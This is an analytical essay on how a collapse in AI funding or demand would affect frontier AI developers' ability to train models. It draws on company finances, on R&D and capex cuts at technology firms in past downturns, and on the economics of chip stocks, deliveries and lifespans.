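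Its run rate in October 2026 suggests that growth over the year may come close to tenfold. But a developer that had bet everything on the trend would need another tenfold rise in 2027 to pay for its computers, and good but slower growth that year wouldn't be enough.

Patel objected that a company expecting AI to match a country of geniuses within a few years should want to buy far more compute. Amodei replied that such systems might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and a company that had bought for the earlier date would go bankrupt while it waited. A developer can therefore be confident about the technology and still limit its orders, because payments start on a fixed date and revenue may come later than expected.

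Amodei also described what happens when demand falls short of a developer's forecast. In his simplified example, a company's only cost is $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half the computing to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half for training, so it makes a $50 billion profit.

Suppose its customers then halve their spending. Revenue falls to $75 billion, and serving them takes only $25 billion worth of computing. The company now loses $25 billion a year, but it has $75 billion worth of computing left for research, 50% more than before. Amodei made the same point in general terms: "you train stronger models, but you're not profitable."

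If demand collapsed, researchers could therefore have more computing power at first. This would last only while the company could cover its losses, and managers might well cut the research staff who would use the machines. Even so, the first models released after revenue collapsed could be larger than one would expect from the company's finances.

### OpenAI's shorter runway

OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic and much larger losses. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Exame (2026). Deutscher (2026) reports that OpenAI received $11 billion on 6 November, the first part of a funding round of up to $20 billion. The $11 billion would cover about ten and a half weeks of losses at that rate, or somewhat longer because the loss includes stock pay, which doesn't use cash.

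The round was still incomplete at the start of December, although OpenAI had lowered its target from $30 billion and given investors more time to join. OpenAI can't borrow cheaply instead, because the main agencies haven't rated its credit. It had also planned to list its shares in 2026 but now expects to do so in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had delayed the listing to address safety concerns. The delay leaves OpenAI without public shareholders' money for at least a few more months.

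Anthropic was raising record sums from the same nervous investors. They ordered almost seven times as many shares as it offered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Investors evidently still had money for AI in November, but they were choosing between developers.

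OpenAI's annualised revenue also stayed flat at about $50 billion from September to November, short of its internal target. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, attributed much of the shortfall to the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, down from the nearly $70 billion it had told them a month before.

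The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at only $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. If customers kept paying at the November rate of $50 billion a year, revenue would fall $55 billion short of that forecast, a gap nearly three times the size of the funding round.

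The unfinished round does not immediately threaten OpenAI's survival, since the company said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. The Korean report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) describes this as cash, but it is unclear from the Wall Street Journal's wording whether all of it is. If it is all cash, adding the $11 billion brings the total to about $141 billion.

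OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and loss imply costs of $23.5 billion for the quarter, or $94 billion a year. If revenue were $50 billion a year, the annual shortfall would be $44 billion, and $141 billion would cover it for a little over three years. If revenue were half that, the shortfall would be $69 billion and the money would last about two years.

Both estimates are based on costs staying at their third-quarter level, but OpenAI does not plan to hold them there. Its $750 billion of computing commitments would cost almost $190 billion a year if spread evenly over four years. Even if OpenAI put all its revenue from customers towards these commitments, it would be nearly $140 billion short each year and would run out of money in about 12 months. The payments will probably start lower and rise as data centres open, so the money would last longer than that.

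How long a developer could keep paying for training runs depends heavily on how firm its spending commitments are. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that critics doubt the reliability of OpenAI's "non-binding spending commitments". This is a worry for suppliers, but it could help OpenAI survive. A company that can cancel half its orders can make its cash last much longer than one that must pay for them all, though it will have fewer computers for its next models.

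OpenAI's suppliers may also be willing to wait for their money. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. If it insisted on full payment and OpenAI failed, it would lose a major customer and the value of its stake, so OpenAI could probably postpone some bills in a crisis. Oracle would probably be less patient because its finances are weaker.

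### Developers inside larger companies

The formula works less well for developers that are part of profitable companies. Alphabet spends far more on construction than its own models require. Its capital spending for 2026 averages over $50 billion a quarter, and cutting that by less than a fifth would have eliminated its cash shortfall in the September quarter.

Anthropic's research computing cost $1 billion a month in early 2026. Computing on that scale would cost Alphabet $3 billion a quarter, about 6 percent of its capital spending. Alphabet could delay data centres meant for cloud customers and keep training its Gemini models. Meta could also pay for training from its advertising profits. A severe funding shortage would limit how fast these two companies expand but wouldn't stop them training models of the present size.

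Alphabet and Meta are more likely to slow down by choice than for lack of money. Their managers would weigh AI research against dividends, share buybacks and other projects, and a research group inside a large company has no cash of its own to fall back on if the parent cuts its budget. A recession that hurt advertising would also reduce the profits that pay for their research, even if demand for AI held up.

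SpaceX is harder to assess because it funds rockets and satellites as well as xAI. It raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and the total rose to $86 billion after its underwriters bought more shares, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. The $86 billion would pay for about seven years of research computing at $1 billion a month, but only if SpaceX spent it on nothing else.

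Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year to rent chips, which is more than enough to fund research computing on that scale. In a demand failure, Anthropic might give notice, and SpaceX would lose that income within three months. But SpaceX would get the chips back, and if it could afford the electricity and staff, xAI could use them for its own training and might be able to do a larger run.

### Chinese and European developers

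In China, Alibaba and ByteDance, like Alphabet and Meta, can train models without raising money from AI investors. Alibaba sells cloud services and runs online shops, and ByteDance earns most of its money from advertising and its video apps. A fall in American share prices would affect them only indirectly. American export controls restrict which chips they can buy, so a shortage of advanced chips may limit their training before a shortage of money does.

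DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose trading profits paid for its early work. Its ability to keep operating has therefore depended more on the fund's results and its founder's priorities than on customer revenue. Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France are closer to OpenAI's position because they have relied on outside investors to fund their growth. But they spend much less than OpenAI, so a given sum can last them longer.

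A small developer may survive a bust easily and still be unable to afford a frontier training run. A company with $2 billion and a shortfall of $500 million a year has four years of runway, more than OpenAI has. But the same $2 billion would cover only two months of research computing at Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026. The company would have to find much cheaper methods, work with a richer partner or accept that its models would fall behind. Government money might also help Mistral and the Chinese companies.

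### How each developer would fare

The estimates below treat a halving of revenue as a demand failure and assume that no developer is rescued or taken over. The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the calculations above. The others are rougher judgments based on who funds each developer.

| Developer | Repricing | Funding drought of about two years | Demand failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Keeps training | Keeps training, builds fewer data centres | Keeps training on other profits, cuts capacity for cloud customers |
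| Meta | Keeps training | Keeps training, builds less | Can keep training if advertising holds up and managers remain committed |
| Anthropic | Keeps training and expanding | Can pay its bills, but computers may arrive late | Runs short around early 2029 unless it renegotiates contracts |
| OpenAI | Keeps training, but raises less than it hoped | Lasts about three years at present spending, so must delay or cancel much of its expansion | Lasts about two years at present spending, and less if new contracts start on time |
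| xAI (SpaceX) | Keeps training | Competes with rockets and satellites for SpaceX's cash | May lose $15 billion a year in rent but regain the chips |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Keep training | Keep training, with chips a tighter limit than money | Keep training on other profits, probably more slowly |
| DeepSeek | Little direct effect | Depends on its owner's willingness to pay | Depends on its owner's willingness to pay |
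| Moonshot and Mistral | Keep training, but give up more of the company in the next round | Can survive by cutting costs, but struggle to fund larger runs | Probably give up training at the frontier without a richer partner |

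## What technology companies cut in 2001, 2008 and 2022

A company that can afford to keep training models may still spend the money on something else. When share prices fell steeply in 2001, 2008 and 2022, large technology companies faced similar decisions, and most kept paying their researchers but spent less on buildings and machines.

Companies report research and development (R&D) spending separately from capex. The table gives both in billions of dollars, from their annual reports. Each row covers one year at the start of a downturn, one at or near the trough, and one in the recovery.

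| Company | Fiscal years | R&D | Capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2001, 2003, 2006 | 3.9, 3.1, 4.1 | 2.3, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Intel | 2001, 2003, 2005 | 3.8, 4.4, 5.1 | 7.3, 3.7, 5.8 |
| Microsoft | 2001, 2002, 2003 | 4.4, 4.3, 4.7 | 1.1, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Google | 2008, 2009, 2010 | 2.8, 2.8, 3.8 | 2.4, 0.8, 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 2009, 2010, 2011 | 9.0, 8.7, 9.0 | 3.1, 2.0, 2.4 |
| Meta | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 35.3, 38.5, 43.9 | 32.0, 28.1, 39.2 |
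| Amazon | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 73.2, 85.6, 88.5 | 63.6, 52.7, 83.0 |
| Alphabet | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 39.5, 45.4, 49.3 | 31.5, 32.3, 52.5 |

Microsoft's R&D figures for 2001 to 2003 are the ones it first published, before it changed how it accounted for stock-based pay. Amazon doesn't report R&D separately, so its figures also include the cost of running much of its computing infrastructure.

### The telecoms crash

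Lucent, which made equipment for telephone networks and owned the research organisation Bell Labs, is missing from the table because it never recovered. It merged with its French rival Alcatel in 2006. Between its 2001 and 2003 fiscal years, Lucent's revenue fell by 60 percent, from $21.3 billion to $8.5 billion. Its R&D spending fell roughly in proportion, by 58 percent, from $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion.

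Lucent's cuts were uneven. From 2002 to 2003, its spending on mobile network research rose from about $0.90 billion to $0.95 billion, while its spending on other research fell from about $1.4 billion to $0.5 billion. It had already abandoned the optical networking products of Chromatis, which it had bought a year earlier, and written off about $4 billion.

Lucent had also lent customers money to buy its equipment. Telephone companies had laid far more fibre than they could use, and some went bankrupt. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion over two years for bad debts and customer loans. Nvidia's promises to CoreWeave and OpenAI expose it to similar losses, although Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was.

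Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was in far better shape and could have afforded to keep its research budget steady. It held $21.2 billion in cash and investments in late 2002, and its profit almost doubled in fiscal 2003, to $3.6 billion, on unchanged revenue of $18.9 billion. Yet it spent about a fifth less on research that year than in 2001. In the quarter to October 2002, it cut R&D by 10 percent from a year earlier, to $824 million, even though its sales had risen by 9 percent.

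Cisco was even slower to resume investing in buildings and equipment. In the first quarter of fiscal 2004, it spent $173 million on them, up from $122 million a year earlier but far below its 2001 rate.

Intel and Microsoft depended less on telephone companies. Intel's revenue fell by about a fifth in 2001, but in 2003 the company spent 15 percent more on R&D than in 2001 and half as much on factories and equipment. Microsoft cut R&D by 2 percent and capital spending by 30 percent in fiscal 2002. Apple, then a much smaller company, raised R&D from $446 million to $471 million in fiscal 2003.

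Research spending across American industry fell much less than at Lucent. *Largest Single-Year Decline in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2002* (Wolfe, 2004) gives estimates from the US National Science Foundation's annual survey of companies. Total industrial R&D fell 3.9 percent, from $198.5 billion in 2001 to $190.8 billion in 2002. This was the largest single-year drop since the survey began in 1953, although the 1970 drop was larger after adjusting for inflation. The foundation redesigned its sample in 2002, and Wolfe cautions that sampling may affect comparisons between years.

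The part that companies paid for themselves fell by $7.2 billion, to $174.4 billion. It had risen slightly the year before, from $180.4 billion to $181.6 billion, according to figures relayed by SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes regional innovation. Lucent cut its R&D by $1.2 billion between fiscal 2001 and 2002, equivalent to about a sixth of the national fall. The comparison is rough, since Lucent did some of its research abroad, but it shows how a small national decline can conceal a collapse in the industry at the centre of a crash. Telecoms equipment makers spent $15.2 billion of their own money on R&D in 2001, according to the National Science Foundation, more than any other manufacturing industry it listed except motor vehicles.

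### The financial crisis

Google's capex fell 66 percent, from $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009, while its R&D spending rose 2 percent. Google was still growing and had more than $20 billion in cash, so it could easily have gone on building. Its managers presumably thought they had enough data centres for the traffic they expected. In 2010 capex rose to $4.0 billion, although nearly half of that went on an office building in New York.

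Microsoft announced in January 2009 that it would cut up to 5,000 jobs, some of them in research and development. Its R&D spending still reached $9.0 billion that fiscal year. The next year it fell by 3 percent, while capital spending fell by 37 percent. Cisco said in its 2009 annual report that it had cut travel and meeting costs to avoid layoffs that would have affected product development. It spent $5.2 billion on R&D that year.

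American business R&D as a whole followed much the same course as in 2002. It fell 4 percent, from about $291 billion in 2008 to $279 billion in 2010, according to the National Science Foundation.

### The technology slump of 2022

Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. Investors were unhappy about its slowing advertising sales and its high spending on virtual reality and data centres. That October, Meta forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023. It lowered that range several times and spent $28.1 billion.

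Meta also announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 the following March. Its R&D spending still rose by 9 percent in 2023, although that total includes its large spending on virtual reality as well as AI.

Meta protected its AI computing while it cut other capital spending. It stopped work on some data centres to redesign them for AI, and in July 2023 it attributed its latest reduction in capital spending partly to savings on non-AI servers. It also said that late projects and deliveries had pushed some spending into 2024, so part of the reduction was only a delay.

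Amazon cut 27,000 office jobs and reduced its capex by 17 percent in 2023. The capex savings came mainly from warehouses and transport, after it had expanded too fast during the pandemic. It planned to spend more on cloud computing, including systems for generative AI. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs and spent less on offices but more on servers, so its capex rose by 2 percent. Some of these companies also cut teams that worked on AI ethics.

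The timing makes 2022 a poor test of how AI would do in a bust. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after Meta's first layoffs, and every large technology company soon wanted to enter the AI business. The companies were cutting spending on disappointing projects to pay for AI, which might itself be the disappointing project in an AI bust.

### Why companies protect research

Researchers' pay is most of the cost of ordinary corporate research. According to Martinsson (2009), in *Equity Financing and Innovation*, companies are reluctant to dismiss researchers because they have spent time and money training them, and because the researchers may take knowledge of the company's projects to a rival. A company can put off building a planned data centre for a year at much lower cost.

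Companies therefore try to keep research spending steady, which requires a dependable source of money. *Financing R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) found that large established companies prefer to pay for research from internal funds and manage their cash flow to make sure they can. Debt suits research badly because a lender can't easily seize and resell a half-finished idea. *Investment and Research and Development at the Firm Level* (Hall, 1992) found that companies that did more research tended to carry much less debt, and that taxes did not explain the difference.

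A recession can be a good time for research because companies lose fewer sales when they move engineers from rushing out products to longer projects. Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested this on 13,000 French companies from 1994 to 2004, in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012). Companies that could borrow freely did more research in bad times. Those that had trouble borrowing did less, but only in industries that rely heavily on outside money or have few physical assets to offer as security.

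Companies short of credit also cut research sharply in recessions and did not increase it by as much in the upturns that followed, so they did not make up all of what they had cut.

### Companies that depend on investors

Young companies seldom make enough profit to pay for all their research, so they depend more on the stock market. In *Financing innovation and growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) tested how much this mattered during the American R&D boom of the 1990s. They studied listed companies in seven high-technology industries, including software, drugs and computers, from 1990 to 2004. They counted a company as young for the first 15 years after its share price appeared in their database, and as mature after that.

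Their difficulty was that good prospects encourage a company to do more research and also make its shares easier to sell. A simple correlation between the two would therefore prove little. They used a model in which a company's past research spending reflects its plans and expectations, and then asked whether money made any further difference. In simplified form:

R&D this year = a × (R&D last year) − b × (R&D last year)² + c × cash flow + d × money from new shares + other factors

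The model divides each amount by the company's total assets to make large and small companies comparable. If a company already has all the money it needs, a and b should be close to 1, and extra money should not raise research spending. A positive c or d suggests that the company would have done more research if it could have paid for it.

Cash flow and new shares both had significant effects at young companies but not at mature ones. These effects were large enough that changes in the funding available could explain most of the boom. The result depends on the model's assumption about expectations, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. But *R&D and internal finance* (1994), a study of 179 small high-technology companies, also found that their research depended strongly on the cash they generated.

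Martinsson repeated the test on about 700 listed companies in Britain and nine other European countries. In Britain, recently listed companies raised new share capital worth 103 percent of their assets in 2000 but only 41 percent in 2001, and their research depended on that money, as it had in the United States. On the Continent the figure fell further, from 70 percent to 9 percent, but Martinsson found no link between share sales and research there, because companies' research depended on cash flow instead. A collapse in share sales therefore damages research only at companies that had been using the proceeds to pay for it.

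Cash reserves can limit research cuts when companies lose access to investors. According to *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* (2011), young American companies used their reserves to reduce the swings in their research spending by about 75 percent during the boom and bust in share issues from 1998 to 2002. At that rate, a company that would otherwise have cut research by 40 percent would cut it by about 10 percent. The money Anthropic raised in November 2026 could do the same, at least until its larger computing bills fall due.

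Age is only a stand-in for dependence on investors. Meta listed its shares in 2012, so it would still count as young in 2026, but it earns enough from advertising to pay for its own research. OpenAI, which has large losses and an unfinished funding round, is much more like the young companies in these studies.

### What investors are willing to try

A bust may also change which ideas investors fund. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004. The chance of bankruptcy was about 35 percent for a startup funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile of funding activity) and 20 percent for one funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile).

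Among startups that reached the stock market, those funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more when they listed than those funded in quieter ones. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Investors seem to have taken bigger risks in booms, rather than simply backing worse companies, and this produced more failures and larger successes. In early 1999, for example, Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google, although Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated internet search. It sold its stake in 2005 for $4 billion.

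Booms may also produce riskier startups because promising but uncertain technologies attract money. To separate the two explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to give money to buyout and venture funds together. When venture investment rose for this reason, startups still became riskier and more inventive, which suggests that the extra money itself changed what investors were willing to fund.

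If AI funding became scarce, a startup with an unfamiliar way of building models would probably find it harder to raise money than one selling a reliable product based on existing models. The number of AI companies could therefore recover before investors were willing to fund unusual research again.

### Whether AI research would get the same protection

The record is encouraging for AI research inside the richest companies. If Alphabet cut its capex by two thirds, as Google did in 2009, its 2026 budget would fall from just over $200 billion to about $70 billion. That is still more than Alphabet spent on capex in 2024, and several times the cost of research computing on Anthropic's scale.

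Intel is a better comparison than a software company because its engineers needed costly factories to test new ways of making chips. Intel could halve its capex and still raise R&D because most of its factories served customers and only a small part of the equipment was for research. The same is true of Alphabet's data centres. But most of Anthropic's computing goes on research and its own use of its models, so to make a deep cut it would have to reduce research or turn customers away.

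The usual reasons for protecting research from cuts apply much more to researchers than to computers. A developer that lets a chip rental expire loses no trained staff and gives away no secrets, and it can rent again when it has money. A developer that must choose will probably keep its researchers and give them fewer computers. The research payroll could then hold steady while experiments became fewer and smaller. Long contracts limit this saving, since a developer that must pay for the computers anyway has little reason to leave them idle.

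Accounting can also make research spending look steadier than it is at a company that owns its chips. The company records the purchase as capex, then charges the cost to R&D gradually as the chips wear out or become obsolete. Suppose that each year it spends $4 billion on researchers and $6 billion on research chips that last five years. After five years, its reported R&D is $10 billion a year. If it then cuts chip purchases by two thirds, to $2 billion, reported R&D falls only to $9.2 billion in the first year and $8.4 billion in the second, which hides most of the cut. A developer that rents its computers normally records the rent as a cost straight away, so its accounts would show a cut much sooner.

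AI research also depends more on lenders than earlier research did. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that credit market development modestly affected companies' investment in physical assets but had no effect on their R&D, for which access to the stock market mattered more. Frontier AI research needs an unusual amount of physical equipment, and other companies often borrow to buy it, so tight credit can delay research even at a developer with no debt. But chips and signed contracts give lenders some security, which most research projects cannot offer.

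Companies also protected their research better when the crash had not hit their main business. Google's advertising business survived 2009, and Intel could still sell processors in 2002, but Lucent's customers had stopped buying. In a funding drought, Alphabet and Meta would probably behave more like Google and Intel. A company that sells little besides AI would be closer to Lucent's position in a demand failure and might have to cut research almost as fast as its revenue fell.

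## What happens to computers already built or ordered

A developer that stops buying chips still has the ones it bought earlier, so computing power falls more slowly than spending. The lag depends on how long chips last and how many are already on order.

### The stock and the yearly additions

Suppose every chip lasts five years, and that over the past five years companies added 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of computing power. They now have a stock of 15.5 units. A bust then cuts the yearly additions to 4, 2, 2 and 2:

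| Year | Added | Retired | Stock | Stock if additions had kept doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.25 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 19 | 31 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 62 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 124 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 248 |

Before the bust, the stock was doubling every year. Its growth nearly stops within two years, but it doesn't shrink until the fourth year, even though purchases have fallen by three quarters. The steepest drop comes in the fifth year, when the 8 units bought just before the bust wear out and the stock falls to 12.

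In this example, researchers have more computing power for four years than they had when the bust began. But by the second year they have less than a third of what they would have had without the bust. The effect on AI progress depends on how heavily that progress relies on computing power continuing to grow, rather than just being plentiful.

The real stock is even younger than the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. OpenAI, which rents nearly all of its computers, used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then, it had been using more than three quarters of its computing power for less than a year, and most of it probably ran on fairly new chips. Few of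 those chips will wear out in the next year or two.

### Orders already on the way

Deliveries also continue for a while after companies stop ordering. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee the value of nine data-centre buildings that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Ohio. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its fiscal year starting on 31 January 2028, at least 17 months after the agreement. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic orders for $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-designed chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031.

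In the example, if the next 16 units were already paid for and under construction, the stock of computers would reach 31 units before the cut had any effect. Because of this delay, the reader who debated an AI stock crash with Todd came to think it less likely that falling investment and slower progress would reinforce each other.

The same delay would apply when funding returned. If computers arrive 18 months after companies order them, a funding drought lasting through 2027 and 2028 would reduce deliveries from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The shortage of new computers could therefore be worst after investors had become enthusiastic again.

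Some computers on order would never arrive, though. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that Nvidia reduced its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion in November 2026, and that it will honour them only if the neoclouds find the money to buy the equipment. Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio take effect only once each building is finished, so they would not compensate anyone for a half-built one. If lenders refused to pay for the rest of the construction, deliveries could fall within months.

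### Why a bankrupt owner's chips keep running

The owner of a chip can't recover its price by switching it off, so they will keep it running as long as customers pay more to rent it than they spend on electricity, repairs and space.

Suppose a neocloud needs $1.20 an hour from each chip to repay its loans and another 50 cents to run it. If the rent falls to $1.00, the company can't pay its lenders and goes bankrupt. But the chip still earns 50 cents an hour more than it costs to run, or about $4,400 a year, so the lenders will either keep renting it out or sell it to someone who will. A buyer who pays $8,800 for it will recover the money in two years if the rent holds. The bankruptcy changes who owns the chip and wipes out much of the debt, but it doesn't reduce the number of computers in the world.

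AI chips rented in 2026 for far more than their electricity cost. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used roughly 1.6 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2024. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power would cost about 16 cents an hour. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) lists an eight-H100 server in northwest China at 87,000 yuan a month, or about $2.25 per chip per hour. The rent could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity, though perhaps not repairs and space.

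Creditors usually have good reason to keep the computers running. The banks arranging CoreWeave's new loan, for example, would have a claim on chips in Dalton, Georgia, and on Meta's contract to use them. If CoreWeave failed, the banks would want Meta to keep using the chips and paying for them. A bankruptcy could still stop some machines temporarily, for instance if creditors disputed who owned them or a landlord wanted the building back.

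If demand failed, chips could sit idle for longer. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that an H100 becomes almost worthless if its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. Owners would switch off their oldest chips first, because those use the most power per calculation.

### What developers use their computers for

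A developer that can't get more computers can still change how it uses the ones it has. In 2024, OpenAI spent only a small share of its computing budget on the final training runs for its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating training data and models it never released.

Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports that OpenAI would spend $1.8 billion on serving customers that year and about $5 billion on research and development. For the final training run of GPT-4.5, the largest model, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the cost is about $400 million. For the other models, it estimated how many calculations the training had taken and the cost of renting chips to do them.

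All the final runs together cost about $0.5 billion, or 7 percent of OpenAI's computing budget. Other research took about two thirds of the budget, and serving customers took a little over a quarter. The budget figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include forecasts for the last months of the year.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual by using the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

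OpenAI's largest training runs have not always grown with its research budget. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, up from $5 billion. By 2025 OpenAI was splitting its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its computing power to serve customers in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44 percent a year earlier.

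Suppose a developer uses 50 of every 100 units of computing to serve customers, 45 for experiments and 5 for final runs. It could quadruple its final runs to 20 units by cutting experiments by a third, to 30. OpenAI's total computing power grew by about the same factor in each of 2024 and 2025, so the developer could make up for roughly one year of lost growth in its final runs. It could hardly do this again, because another quadrupling would take 80 of its 100 units. The developer would also be risking more money on designs that it had tested less.

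Moving chips from serving customers to training is harder in practice because a large training run needs many chips of the same kind connected by a fast network, while chips that serve customers can be spread across many sites. But some capacity clearly suits both uses. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it also rents chips to Anthropic.

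A developer could also keep its model the same size and let it work longer on each question, which takes more computing when customers use it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concluded that developers should use similar amounts of computing to train models and to run them, if they can freely trade one for the other without changing performance. A company that couldn't afford a larger training run might improve its results this way, but each answer would cost more.

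In a funding drought, developers short of cash would shift computers from research to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and it says customers want more than it can supply. Moving a further $100 million of computing from research to customers might bring in less than $700 million, since the most eager customers have probably already bought, but it would still bring in far more that year than an experiment would. Research could therefore lose computing power even if a developer's total stayed the same. In a demand failure, as in Dario Amodei's example, the computers that customers no longer needed would be free for research.

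### Unused fibre after the telecoms crash

The telecoms crash of 2001 is the usual example of equipment that proved useful after its owners had failed. Digging a trench costs far more than the glass fibre in it, so telephone companies laid many strands at once. They left most strands unlit, without the lasers and electronics that send data. According to *Caution and Opportunity* (Wu, 2025), the boom produced more than 80 million miles of fibre worldwide. Engineers were also learning to send more data through each strand, which made the glut of capacity worse.

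Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. The Singaporean company ST Telemedia later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. The network kept carrying traffic throughout, and the American operator Level 3 bought the company in 2011. Owners who bought cables this cheaply could make money at prices that would have ruined the original builders. Wu credits the cheap fibre with greatly lowering the cost of internet access, even though many of the original investors never made a profit.

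A buyer of a failed neocloud could likewise afford to charge low rents. The main objection to the comparison is that fibre lasts for decades and chips don't. A strand of fibre could sit unused for ten years until there was enough traffic to fill it. A chip with a five-year life would lose two fifths of it in two years of storage, because better chips would keep coming out even while it was switched off.

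Some AI spending resembles the spending on fibre. Buildings and grid connections should last for decades, and Wu expects them to remain useful whatever happens to the companies that paid for them. But by September 2026, Microsoft was putting about three quarters of its capital spending into processors and other short-lived equipment. The telephone companies' electronics also aged quickly, but the owners of unused fibre had not yet bought the electronics for it.

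Demand for the existing equipment also differs. Most of the fibre was unused in 2001. At the start of September 2026, by contrast, customers were renting 90 percent of the available capacity on A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. A loss of funding alone would therefore leave few spare computers to buy cheaply, but a collapse in demand could leave many, and they would lose value while idle.

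### How long chips last

Estimates of a chip's life range from one year to about ten, partly because people define the end of that life differently. It can mean when the chip breaks, when running it is no longer worth the electricity, or when it becomes too slow to train the newest models.

The shortest estimates of how long AI chips last come largely from one unnamed Google architect. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites the architect's claim that graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI chips) survive one to two years at the usual rate of use, and three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports the same claim, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

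In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, estimates that about 9 percent of AI chips fail each year, nearly twice the rate he gives for ordinary processors. If the 9 percent rate stayed constant, 75 percent of chips would still work after three years and 62 percent after five. Bader thinks a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months and for serving customers for another five years. In the same article, an expert named DeStefano estimates that chips can physically last five to ten years but are economically useful for only three to five.

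Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, collected evidence that chips last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old chips of its own design in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Amazon may have replaced broken chips inside those servers, so its claim doesn't show how often chips fail. Goedecke also cites an anonymous comment that fewer than 20 percent of a university's chips had failed in six years, which works out to less than 4 percent a year.

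Cloud companies' accounts are a poor guide to how long chips will last. Before the AI boom, the companies typically assumed that servers and chips would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI's US$400 billion problem* (2025). Assuming a longer life spreads a chip's cost over more years and raises profits today, so managers have a reason to choose optimistic estimates. But companies were already lengthening their estimates before the boom. Amazon raised its figure for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), which defends the longer estimates.

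### What older chips rent for

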